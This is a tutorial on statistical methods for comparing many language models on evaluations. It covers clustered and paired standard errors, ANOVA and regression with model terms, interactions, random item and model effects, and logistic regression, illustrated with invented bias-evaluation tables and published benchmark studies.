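# Statistical practice for evaluating many language models: analysis of variance, regression, effect sizes and multiple testing

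## Evaluation scores as statistical data

To evaluate a language model, researchers give it a list of questions or tasks, grade each answer and summarise the grades, most often as a percentage correct. A benchmark is an evaluation with a published question list that anyone can reuse. Some evaluations measure ability, for example in mathematics or programming, while others measure behaviour, such as whether a model treats people differently when a question mentions their race, gender or age. Researchers now commonly compare many models on thousands of questions, under several wordings, and analyse the results with methods from older experimental sciences. Analysis of variance (ANOVA) splits the variation in scores into parts due to the model, the question and other factors. Ordinary least squares (OLS) regression fits a linear equation to the scores by minimising squared errors.

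Both methods treat scores as measurements with random error, a fairly recent practice in this field. When Miller (2024) set out formulas for that error in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, developers commonly printed the highest score in bold without testing whether its lead could be due to chance.

### One row per answer

The raw data form a table with one row for each answer. The rows below come from an invented bias evaluation in which a grader gives 1 to an answer free of stereotypes and 0 to an answer that relies on one.

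| Model | Item | Bias category | Prompt version | Repeat | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Gender | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | Gender | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A | 1 | Gender | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 2 | Age | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | Gender | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | Gender | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | Gender | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | Age | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An item is one question, scenario or prompt. The bias category is the group or attribute that the item concerns. A prompt version is one wording of the item or of the instructions around it, and a repeat is a new answer from the same model to the same wording. Repeats can differ, as model A's first two rows do, because language models normally generate text partly at random.

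Such tables grow quickly. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, measured sycophancy, the tendency to please a user at the expense of accuracy, in eight versions of Google's Gemini. With 350 prompts and three sets of instructions, the design had 8 × 350 × 3 = 8,400 cells. The data file had 8,830 rows because Keough had run 136 of the cells more than once. Eighty-seven cells appeared five times each and so counted five times in every average. Keeping one row per cell changed average sycophancy without protective instructions only slightly, from 2.21 to 2.22 on a five-point scale. This check requires the individual rows, but evaluators often publish only averages.

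### What counts as one model

In the first column, "Model A" must refer to one model identity, meaning a particular language model in a particular version and configuration. Otherwise, the same name can cover quite different things. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites two published scores, 63.7 and 48.8, for Meta's LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. The gap came from the evaluation harness, the software that formats the questions and grades the answers.

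At a minimum, the label should specify the developer's name for the model, its version and its size. It should also specify the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every question), the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before answering, and the sampling settings. Tools can also affect scores. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing the scaffold, the software that lets a model act as an agent, shifted scores on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, both 2025 models. The company that hosts a model can affect results too. In one of Epoch AI's tests, a host never received the requested reasoning setting, so three supposedly different configurations performed alike.

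Evaluation settings also change between model releases. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Anthropic ran SWE-bench Verified with reasoning off for Claude Opus 4.5, averaging 5 trials, and with reasoning on for Opus 4.6, averaging 25. The difference between the two scores therefore combines the effects of the new model and the new setting.

There is more than one defensible definition of a single model. When Epoch AI combines benchmarks, it merges a model's reasoning settings and hosts into one entry and keeps the highest score, because it wants to measure the upper end of what the model can do. This suits a study of peak capability better than a comparison of averages, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to rise with the number of attempts, and well-known models get more attempts.

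### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Suppose a model solves half of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark. Another 164 problems of the same kind would have given a somewhat different percentage. The standard error is the typical size of that chance variation. In this example, where each problem is scored right or wrong, it is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 164) = 0.039, or 3.9 percentage points. Because the number of problems is under the square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many problems.

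A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the score, which here gives 50 ± 1.96 × 3.9, or roughly 42% to 58%. Over repeated samples, 95% of the intervals computed in this way would contain the true value (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*). Readers often mistake the 95% for the probability that the one interval in front of them contains the true value, and the review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that such overconfidence remains common. The standard error formula also fails on small benchmarks. For a model that answers all of 20 questions correctly, it gives √(1 × 0 / 20) = 0, so the interval has zero width even though 20 questions are too few to determine the true score exactly.

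When two models are compared, the p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good. In Miller's running example, one fictional model leads another by 2.5 points on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, with a standard error of 0.7. The lead is 2.5 / 0.7 = 3.6 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 4 times in 10,000, so p ≈ 0.0004. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) lists the American Statistical Association's cautions about p-values, two of which matter throughout what follows. A p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, and it does not measure how large or important a difference is, which is what effect sizes are for.

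### Fixed and random effects

Statistical models of evaluation scores build each score from parts. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, uses this one:

score = overall mean + model effect + item effect + residual

Suppose two models average 52% and 48%. The overall mean is 50, and the model effects are +2 and −2. These are fixed effects because the analyst wants to know their values for these particular models. Now suppose one item is easy and another hard, with item effects of +20 and −20. The analyst is mainly interested in how widely items differ, because that spread determines how much the average would change with other items. Here the standard deviation is √((20² + 20²) / 2) = 20 points. An effect treated as a draw from a larger population, like these item effects, is a random effect. For the better model on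 the easy item, the equation predicts 50 + 2 + 20 = 72. A correct answer scores 100, so the residual is 28.

Whether to treat a factor as fixed or random depends on what the analyst wants to claim. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) treats items and prompt versions as random in order to draw conclusions about all the items and wordings an evaluator might have used. Messing treats models as fixed, since researchers choose them deliberately and rarely want to generalise to a population of models. The same data can support either kind of claim. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026), one test uses school subjects as the sampled units and holds prompt versions fixed, which supports conclusions about new subjects. Another uses prompt versions as the units and measures how much the gap between two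 models depends on wording.

### Accuracy on this benchmark and accuracy on questions like these

A study's estimand is the quantity the study is meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formally distinguishes two estimands that are both called "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark, while generalised accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those.

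The percentage correct estimates both. The error bars differ, because generalised accuracy has an extra source of uncertainty: the evaluator happened to get these questions and could have got others. With n questions and K answers to each, the variance (the square of the standard error) has two parts, as *Beyond the Singular* (2025) sets out:

variance of the average = between-question variance / n + within-question variance / (n × K)

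The first part of the variance arises because questions differ in difficulty, and the second because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries. For benchmark accuracy, the first part does not contribute because the questions are fixed. In Miller's example, a model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. These variances give the following standard errors on 198 questions, the number in the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond.

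| Answers per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 points | 3.6 points |
| 10 | 0.9 points | 2.2 points |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.1 points |

Collecting more answers to the same questions can make the estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as needed, but the uncertainty in generalised accuracy can't fall below 2.1 points without more questions. The difference between two models may therefore be statistically significant on the benchmark but not on similar questions in general. NIST's *New Report* on the publication points out this possibility for GPQA-Diamond.

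Which interval to report depends on how the score will be used. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, accepts a fixed question list as the target in a few cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a set of important open problems. Otherwise people read a score as a sign of some underlying ability, which calls for the wider interval. Wang gives the example of two models that never vary their answers, one of which gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but its lead is little evidence that it is better on true-or-false questions in general, because the random choice of questions alone moves such a count by about 5.

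Prompt wording raises the same issue. If a study uses only one wording, its score is subject to the full variance between wordings, and adding questions does not reduce it. Messing found that MMLU accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings, which is enough to change the ranking of closely matched models.

### Miller's three standard errors

Miller's formulas aim at generalised accuracy. They start from the assumption that the questions are a random draw from a very large, unseen population of questions. The ordinary standard error applies when the draws are independent. Write sᵢ for the score on question i and s̄ for the average over n questions:

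SE = √( [Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1)] / n )

For right-or-wrong scores this is practically √(s̄(1 − s̄) / n), the calculation used above for HumanEval.

Many benchmarks break the assumption of independence. A reading test asks several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of them. The clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE(clustered)² = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

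The sum runs over every ordered pair of different questions i and j in the same cluster (here, the same passage). When both scores in a pair are on the same side of the average, the product of their deviations from it is positive, which increases the standard error. For example, suppose a model answers two questions on each of two passages, getting both right on the first passage and both wrong on the second. The average is 0.5, and the right-or-wrong formula gives SE² = 0.25 / 4 = 0.0625. There are four ordered pairs, and each adds 0.25 to the sum, so the extra term is 4 × 0.25 / 16 = 0.0625. The total SE² is 0.125, or 0.25 / 2, which is what two independent questions would give.

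Miller computed both versions for Anthropic models on two reading tests, DROP and RACE-H, and on MGSM, which consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary SE | Clustered SE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |

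A standard error three times too small is a serious mistake because it treats DROP's 9,622 questions as independent when they provide only as much evidence as roughly 1,000 independent questions. RACE-H has only about three questions per passage, compared with DROP's sixteen, which partly explains the difference between the two benchmarks.

Survey statisticians summarise the loss as the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per cluster and ρ is the correlation between scores in the same cluster. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, checked the design effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark with many variants of each mathematics problem. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. With ρ = 0.74, the design effect for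 10 templates is 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.7, so those 100 problems gave about as much precision as 13 independent ones. In SWE-bench Verified, scores on tasks from the same software repository were much less correlated (ρ was typically about 0.03), and drawing tasks from only a few repositories reduced precision much less.

Benchmark questions can form clusters even when the benchmark doesn't label them. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) measured how close in meaning the questions in several popular benchmarks are and found groups of similar questions in each. This is a reason to check whether scores are clustered, but it doesn't prove that they are, because questions with similar meanings may not produce correlated scores.

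The paired standard error is for two models that answer the same questions. Let dᵢ be model A's score minus model B's on question i, and d̄ the average difference:

SE(paired) = √( [Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1)] / n )

Wang compares the situation to school exams. If one pupil scores 50% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both sat the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap. Subtracting two models' scores on the same questions likewise removes the difficulty they share. The reduction in standard error depends on the correlation r between their scores, since SE(paired)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2r × SE(A) × SE(B). On MATH, Miller's fictional models each have a standard error of 0.7, and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error of their difference is 1.0 if the scores are treated as unrelated samples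 and 0.7 if they are paired. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) gives correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models on popular benchmarks, so pairing usually reduces the standard error, and it only requires keeping the score on each question.

Clustering and pairing can have opposite effects on the standard error. On MGSM, the fictional models differ by 2.7 points. An analyst who treated the 2,500 questions as independent and the models' scores as unrelated would get a standard error of 1.3 and p ≈ 0.03, a significant result. Accounting for both clustering and pairing gives a standard error of 1.7 and p ≈ 0.11, which is not significant. Pairing lowers the standard error here, but clustering the ten translations of each problem raises it by more.

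### Why repeated answers do not add up

Asking a model one question a thousand times gives a very precise estimate of its performance on that question but almost no information about its performance on other questions. Repeated answers to an item share that item's difficulty, so they form a cluster, just as questions about the same passage do. Statisticians call the error of counting them as independent evidence pseudoreplication.

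If a model answers 100 questions 10 times each and averages 50%, pooling all 1,000 answers in the ordinary formula gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. With the evenly spread difficulty used earlier, the correct standard error for generalised accuracy is √((1/12 + 1/60) / 100), or 3.2 points, so the pooled interval is half as wide as it should be. Miller's remedy is to average the repeats for each question, then compute the standard error across the 100 question averages.

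Repeats are still useful because they shrink the within-question part of the variance. In Miller's example, a second answer per question cuts the total variance by a third and four answers cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Miller advises against trying to reduce the within-question variance by setting the model's sampling temperature to zero, which makes the model nearly always give the same answer. On a true-or-false test, a question that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one that it always gets right, and one that it gets right 40% of the time becomes one that it always gets wrong. In the worked example, this triples the between-question variance from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeats cannot reduce that part.

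Paraphrases of the same question are not independent observations either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases. The same principle applies to models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) explains that when a study compares models and averages 20 runs of each, each model supplies one observation, not 20. *GYROval* (2026) concludes that panels of 11 to 20 models provide so few clusters that tests with a nominal 5% error rate give false positives 8% to 12% of the time. That warning applies to claims about language models in general. For the narrower task of ranking named models, the number of independent questions matters more.

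### From two models to many

Miller's formulas cover one score, or one difference between two models. Six models make 15 pairs. When Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models on 1,497 shared questions, five of the 15 differences had p-values below 0.05, and only three remained significant after correction for the number of tests. Testing eight models on nine bias categories each takes 72 tests, and if no model had any bias, about 72 × 0.05 = 3.6 of them would still be expected to be significant. Averaging over the models reduces the number of tests, but it can hide a bias that only some of them have, or one that runs in opposite directions in different models. An analysis of many models and categories therefore needs to separate bias that the models share from differences between them, and to estimate how many of its findings chance would have produced.

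## Analysis of variance and regression with a term for each model

To separate the bias that models share from the differences between them, an analyst can start with a table with one row per model and one column per bias category. In the invented table below, each score is the percentage of a model's answers that rely on a stereotype.

| Model | Gender | Race | Age | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
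| A | 11 | 11 | 14 | 12 |
| B | 19 | 23 | 24 | 22 |
| C | 30 | 33 | 33 | 32 |
| D | 40 | 41 | 45 | 42 |
| Average | 25 | 27 | 29 | 27 |

The model averages differ by up to 30 points and the category averages by only 4. But every model scores 3 to 5 points higher on age than on gender. A test is likely to miss this pattern unless it accounts for which model produced each score.

### Two-factor analysis of variance

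A two-factor ANOVA splits each score into four parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + category effect + residual

A model's effect is its average minus the overall mean of 27, which gives −15, −5, +5 and +15 for the four models. The category effects, calculated the same way, are −2, 0 and +2. The predicted score for model B on gender is therefore 27 − 5 − 2 = 20. The actual score is 19, so the residual is −1. Of the twelve residuals, eight are +1 or −1 and four are zero.

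The next step is to square each part and add up the squares over all twelve scores:

- Model: 3 × (15² + 5² + 5² + 15²) = 1500, because each model has three scores
- Category: 4 × (2² + 0² + 2²) = 32, because each category has four scores
- Residual: 8 × 1² = 8

Squaring each score's distance from the overall mean and adding the squares gives the same total, 1540. The sums match because every model has a score in every category. Squaring a sum of three parts also produces cross products, such as model effect times category effect, but these cancel because the category effects sum to zero within each model. The products that involve residuals also cancel, because the residuals sum to zero in every row and column.

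| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square | F | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1500 | 3 | 500 | 375 | < .001 |
| Category | 32 | 2 | 16 | 12.0 | .008 |
| Residual | 8 | 6 | 1.33 | | |

Degrees of freedom count the values that can vary independently. The four model effects must sum to zero, so any three determine the fourth. The mean square is the sum of squares divided by its degrees of freedom, and F is a factor's mean square divided by the residual mean square. If the categories did not really differ, their averages would still vary by chance, and F would tend to be near 1. Here F(2,6) = 12.0, and chance alone would produce a value at least that large about 8 times in 1,000.

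If the analyst ignores which model produced each score and compares the three columns as groups of four unrelated numbers, the models' sum of squares, 1500, becomes part of the residual sum of squares, which rises to 1508 with 9 degrees of freedom. The test then gives F(2,9) = 16 / 167.6 = 0.095, with p = .91. The gap between age and gender is 4 points in both analyses, but its standard error is larger in this one. With four scores per category, the standard error is √(2 × residual mean square / 4).

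| Analysis | Gap between age and gender | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| With model terms | 4 | 0.82 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Without model terms | 4 | 9.15 | −16.7 to 24.7 |

This analysis uses pairing as Miller does, but it compares categories within each model, whereas Miller compares two models within each question. Mandujano Reyes shows that with two models and shared questions, the F statistic is exactly the square of the paired t statistic. In the comparison of six small open models, the ANOVA F statistic for differences between the models was 4.45 (p = .0005) with a term for each question and 2.90 (p = .013) without those terms.

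### The same calculation as a regression

OLS regression reaches these results through indicator variables, which equal 1 for the rows they describe and 0 for all others. One model and one category serve as the reference and need no indicator. With model A and gender as the reference, the fitted equation for the table is:

score = 10 + 10 × (model B) + 20 × (model C) + 30 × (model D) + 2 × (race) + 4 × (age) + residual

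For model D on age, the regression predicts 10 + 30 + 4 = 44. The ANOVA parts add up to the same number, 27 + 15 + 2 = 44.

ANOVA and the regression must give the same predictions. When the sum of squared residuals is at its minimum, its derivative with respect to each coefficient is zero, so the residuals for each model and for each category sum to zero. Only one set of predictions can meet this condition, and the ANOVA predictions meet it. The F-test is also the same. A regression with model terms alone leaves a residual sum of squares of 40, and adding the two category terms reduces it to 8, so F = ((40 − 8) / 2) / (8 / 6) = 12.0.

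Economists call the model indicators "fixed effects" and often compute the regression by subtracting each model's average from its scores. Model A's row becomes −1, −1, +2, and the category averages of the adjusted scores are −2, 0 and +2, as before. An analyst who subtracts the averages by hand and then runs an ordinary test gets 9 degrees of freedom instead of the correct 6, and F = 18, because the software doesn't account for the four model averages already estimated from the data. Subtracting the averages also removes anything constant within a model, such as its size.

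Model terms change only the standard error of the gap when the table is complete, but they change the estimated gap when scores are missing. Suppose that model D, the most biased of the four, never answered the age items. The age average falls to (14 + 24 + 33) / 3 = 23.7, below the gender average of 25, so bias appears lower on age in the raw averages even though every model tested on both categories scored higher on age. The regression with model terms still estimates a gap of 3.5 points in the original direction because it compares categories within models. Incomplete tables are common because models refuse some items and evaluators add new models late.

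When cells are missing or have unequal numbers of observations, there is no single way to divide the sum of squares among the factors, so statistical software offers several. Type II sums of squares measure what each factor contributes once the other factors are in the regression. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used them in an experiment on six open models from the Gemma and Llama families. Each model saw some complete word pairs and some whose second word it had to invent, then rated how related the two words were from 0 to 100. An OLS regression on 3,456 ratings, with a term for each model, showed that models rated pairs they had completed themselves 12.8 points higher than pairs the experimenters had supplied (F(1, 3445) = 290.5).

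### Interactions

The two-factor equation assumes that, apart from noise, the gap between age and gender is the same in every model. An interaction is a departure from that assumption:

score = overall mean + model effect + category effect + model × category interaction + residual

In a regression, each interaction term is the product of two indicators. The product (model B) × (age) equals 1 only for model B's age score. Four models and three categories need 3 × 2 = 6 such products, which brings the number of coefficients to twelve. With only twelve scores, the equation fits perfectly and leaves no residual variation for estimating noise. Without the interaction terms, model C's residual on age is −1. This may mean that C has slightly less age bias than its other scores suggest, or it may be chance, and one score per cell is not enough to tell which.

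The same limit applies to larger designs. *DEPART* (2026) analyzes 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, with one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It omits the three-way interaction because its data can't separate that interaction from noise. A large residual could therefore come from either or both, although a small one suggests that both are small. *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses* (2026) fits an equation with no interactions and warns readers not to interpret its residual as variation between repeats alone.

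With several scores per cell, an evaluator can estimate the noise from differences within cells and test the interaction against it. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' phrasing, points out that any effect peculiar to one combination of prompt and model recurs on every run. Repeated runs of the same prompt can therefore show that a model reacts unusually to that prompt, but an evaluator needs several different items in a category to show that the model reacts unusually to the whole category.

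Interactions matter most when an effect runs in opposite directions in different models. If two of four models score 6 points higher on age than on gender and the other two score 6 points lower, the category averages are equal and the category sum of squares is zero. A test of the average effect would detect no difference, although all four models treat the two categories differently. Ranjan and colleagues found such a reversal when they spread each trial over several conversational turns instead of one. Three models became more accurate at recognising words that the experimenters had supplied, two became less accurate and one stayed at 100%.

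In a second experiment in the same study, telling the models whether their previous answers were right lowered their accuracy on supplied words from 76.3% to 56.5% and raised it on words they had invented from 38.5% to 56.7%. These changes nearly cancelled when averaged over both kinds of word, with accuracy going from 57.4% to 56.6%, so an analysis without the interaction would have shown almost no effect of feedback.

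Testing each model separately does not replace a test of the interaction. Suppose one model has a gap of 5 points and another a gap of 3, each with a standard error of 2. The first gap is significant (p = .01) and the second is not (p = .13). The gaps differ by 2 points with a standard error of 2.8 (p = .48), so there is no good evidence that the models' gaps differ.

The number of interaction terms grows quickly with the number of models and categories. *DEPART* has hundreds of two-way combinations, and a separate coefficient for each would mostly fit noise. It therefore treats the interactions as random effects, which pulls each estimate towards zero, most strongly where the data are sparse.

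### Clark's language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

A significant category effect supports a claim beyond the table only if the analysis accounts for how the table's contents could have been different. Psychologists have already worked through this problem, which Herbert H. Clark named in his 1973 article *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*.

Ball, Chen and Herley (2024), in *Can We Count on LLMs?*, retell a thought experiment that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One researcher believes that people perform some task better with nouns than with verbs, and another believes the opposite, when in fact there is no difference. Each researcher picks a random set of nouns and verbs and tests many people on them. Any particular set of nouns will be slightly easier or harder than any set of verbs, so with enough participants both researchers can get significant results, in opposite directions.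 Each result is true of the words tested but is weak evidence about nouns and verbs in general. The researchers mistakenly treat the words as fixed when their claims require treating them as a sample. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found that in extreme cases the standard tests of the time produced at least ten times the intended rate of false positives.

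Ball and colleagues found the same problem in tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model. They asked it to count how often "mango" appeared in random 20-word lists of "mango" and "peach", and it answered correctly in 48.2% of 500 trials. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Putting the list before the question raised accuracy to 76.2%, and keeping the original wording but replacing "mango" and "peach" with "airedale" and "aspidistra" lowered it to 29.6%. The margin of error accounted only for variation between lists of the same kind, not for changes to the wording or the words, so it was far too narrow for a claim about whether GPT-4 can count.

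The bias table has the same weakness. All four models presumably answered the same items, so an age item that strongly elicits stereotypes raises every model's age score. The analysis counts that increase as part of the category effect, not the residual. Suppose that items within a category have a standard deviation of 20 points and that each category has 25 items. The choice of items alone then gives each category average a standard error of 20/√25 = 4 points, and the gap between two categories a standard error of 5.7 points. The 4-point gap is well established for these items, but it is not evidence that models stereotype more by age than by gender in general. Adding models would not help, because the analyst needs more items and a regression on individual answers with a random effect for each item.

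*Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) reports that social psychologists who studied prejudice had for decades routinely used photographs of particular Black and white people to represent whole groups, and had seldom allowed for the fact that they could have chosen other photographs. A bias evaluation that represents each group by ten first names has the same problem.

### Models as a fixed list or as a sample

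The analyst can also treat the models as either fixed or a sample. If they are fixed, the conclusion is that A, B, C and D score higher on age than on gender, on average. If they are a sample, the conclusion is about language models in general, or at least a population that these four represent.

Treating models as fixed, as Messing does, suits a company choosing between four products or a regulator auditing named systems. But papers often make claims about the whole population of "language models" in their titles and conclusions. Those claims need the second analysis, along with an argument that the tested models resemble a random draw from that population. This is hard to argue because researchers tend to test popular, cheap or openly available models, and models from one developer share training data and methods.

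To treat models as a sample, many studies replace the model indicators with a random intercept, which assumes that the models' average scores come from a normal distribution. For a claim about an effect, such as the gap between two categories, this is not enough. Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, explain why with equations for human participants. With models in place of participants, and a condition that equals 0 for gender and 1 for age, the random-intercept equation is:

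score = overall intercept + model's intercept + average effect × condition + noise

A model's intercept raises or lowers all of its scores by the same amount, so it cancels when the analyst compares two categories within that model. The equation still gives every model the same effect. A random slope removes that restriction:

score = overall intercept + model's intercept + (average effect + model's own deviation) × condition + noise

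The deviations do not cancel. If the tested models happen to have larger effects than most, the estimated average is too high, and more items will only measure the wrong number more precisely. For M models with n items in each category, the variance of the estimated average effect is:

variance = (variance of the effect between models) / M + 2 × (noise variance) / (M × n)

Adding items reduces only the uncertainty that comes from sampling items. If the effect varies between models with a standard deviation of 4 points, the standard error of the average effect across five independently sampled models is at least 4/√5 = 1.8 points, however many items they answer. The confidence interval extends more than 1.96 standard errors on each side, because the analyst must also estimate the spread between models from only five models.

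| Independent models | Smallest possible standard error | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 points | ±5.0 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points | ±2.9 points |
| 20 | 0.9 points | ±1.9 points |
| 40 | 0.6 points | ±1.3 points |

Leaving out the random slope does more harm as the number of items grows. Suppose that the true average effect over all models is zero, that the effect's standard deviation between models is again 4 points, and that single answers have a noise standard deviation of 40 points. Five models answer 1,000 items in each of two categories. If we ignore differences between items, the random-intercept regression gives a standard error of 0.8 points, when the correct value is 2.0, and 42% of such studies produce a false positive. With 10,000 items per category, the regression's standard error falls to 0.25 and the false positive rate rises to 78%.

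Ranjan and colleagues repeated their analysis of relatedness ratings with a random intercept in place of the model indicators, and the result barely changed. They described this version as more conservative, but the test statistic for who had supplied the word was 290.5 with the indicators and 290.8 with the random intercept. This similarity is expected algebraically, because neither version lets the effect differ between models. They limit their conclusions to the six models they tested, which is appropriate for both analyses.

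### Testing an effect with few models

The simplest way to allow an effect to differ between models is to compute it for each model and treat the results as the data. In the bias table, the gaps between age and gender are 3, 5, 3 and 5, which average 4 with a standard error of 0.58 (t = 6.9 on 3 degrees of freedom, p = .006). *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* notes that when every model answers the same number of items, this kind of averaging is mathematically equivalent to a mixed model, a regression with both fixed and random effects.

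The F-test on the table has the same property. With one score per cell, its residual contains the model × category interaction, so the test compares the category effect with how much that effect varies between models. Barr and colleagues give this as the standard ANOVA test for human participants. An OLS regression with the same model terms, fitted to the thousands of individual answers behind the table, compares the category effect with the noise in single answers instead, and supports a claim only about these four models. Two studies that both report "OLS with model terms" can therefore justify different conclusions, depending on whether each row of the data is an average or a single answer.

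Barr and colleagues recommend including every random slope that the design allows. Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, applies this rule to interactions. If every model answers about two groups with and without a protective prompt, a regression testing whether the prompt narrows the gap between the groups needs a random slope for the interaction itself. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015), in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models*, object that including every possible slope can make real effects harder to detect. Both sides agree that leaving out slopes that do vary produces false positives.

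Studies of language models often include too few models to follow either recommendation. *Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026), a study of conflicting word meanings in translation, tried two equations with model-specific effects. Both gave singular fits, meaning the software estimated some variance as exactly zero or some correlation as perfect, and the study reported a random intercept instead. A singular fit usually means the data cannot support an estimate, and it is not evidence that the effect is the same in every model. Mandujano Reyes once estimated both variance components as zero in simulated data that did contain clusters. When the slopes cannot be estimated, it is safer to report the effect in each model and limit the conclusion to those models.

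*A validity-guided workflow* suggests a minimum of about 20 models for stable variance estimates, and treats results from fewer than five as descriptive. Standard errors clustered by model also allow effects to differ between models, but they need a correction when there are fewer than about 20 models. With only five models, *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) could give only an uncertain estimate of how far the differences between them would persist with other safety benchmarks and scaffolds. The estimate was 0.25 on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.88. Interactions between model and benchmark made up 59% of the random variance.

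Precision depends on the number of independent models. If the 4-point variation in the example lies entirely between developers, ten models from two developers leave a standard error of 4/√2 = 2.8 points, which is larger than the standard error from five unrelated models. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, accounts for related models by giving each model family its own random intercept and its own slope for model size, and warns that the confidence intervals would be too narrow without these terms. *AMEL* (2026), which measured how earlier messages shift a model's judgements, tested 12 models from five providers. Differences between the models' average scores made up only 2.6% of the variance. This figure describes intercepts, so it doesn't show that the effect of earlier messages is equally stable across models, and the paper doesn't extrapolate to untested model families.

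### Scores of 0 and 1

The F-test assumes that residuals are roughly normal and have the same variance in every cell. Residuals from single answers marked right or wrong violate both assumptions. A 0/1 score with probability p of success has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.02 when p is 0.98.

Fitting a linear model to 0/1 scores often does little harm when comparing averages. In a complete table, an OLS coefficient is a difference between percentages, and with hundreds of independent answers per cell those percentages vary almost normally. Robust standard errors allow for unequal variances. Mandujano Reyes recommends checking F-tests on 0/1 scores against a logistic regression or the Friedman test, which ranks the models within each question. On the six-model data, the F-test and the Friedman test both gave p = .0005. The choice between linear and logistic regression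 can still affect small variance components, even when it barely changes the large ones. When Messing analysed MMLU scores with both, differences between items within a subject accounted for 72% of the variance of the average score in the linear version and 71% in the logistic one, but the share due to prompt wording rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

The linear equation does worse near 0% and 100%. If a model averages 98% and a category adds 4 points, it predicts 102%. Logistic regression avoids this by adding up effects on the log-odds:

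log( p / (1 − p) ) = intercept + model effect + category effect

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 60% chance of success corresponds to odds of 1.5. A category effect multiplies the odds by the same factor, the odds ratio, for every model. An odds ratio of 0.5 lowers a 60% success rate to 43%, a drop of 17 points, but lowers a 98% success rate to 96%, a drop of 2 points.

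That example has no interaction on the log-odds scale but a large one in percentage points. An interaction between models with very different averages may therefore depend entirely on the scale, so analysts who report one should say which scale they used. A reversal of direction within models, like the one Ranjan and colleagues found, is an interaction on both scales. Percentage points are usually more relevant to people affected by a system's errors. Log-odds usually describe the pattern more simply when most models are close to 0% or 100%.

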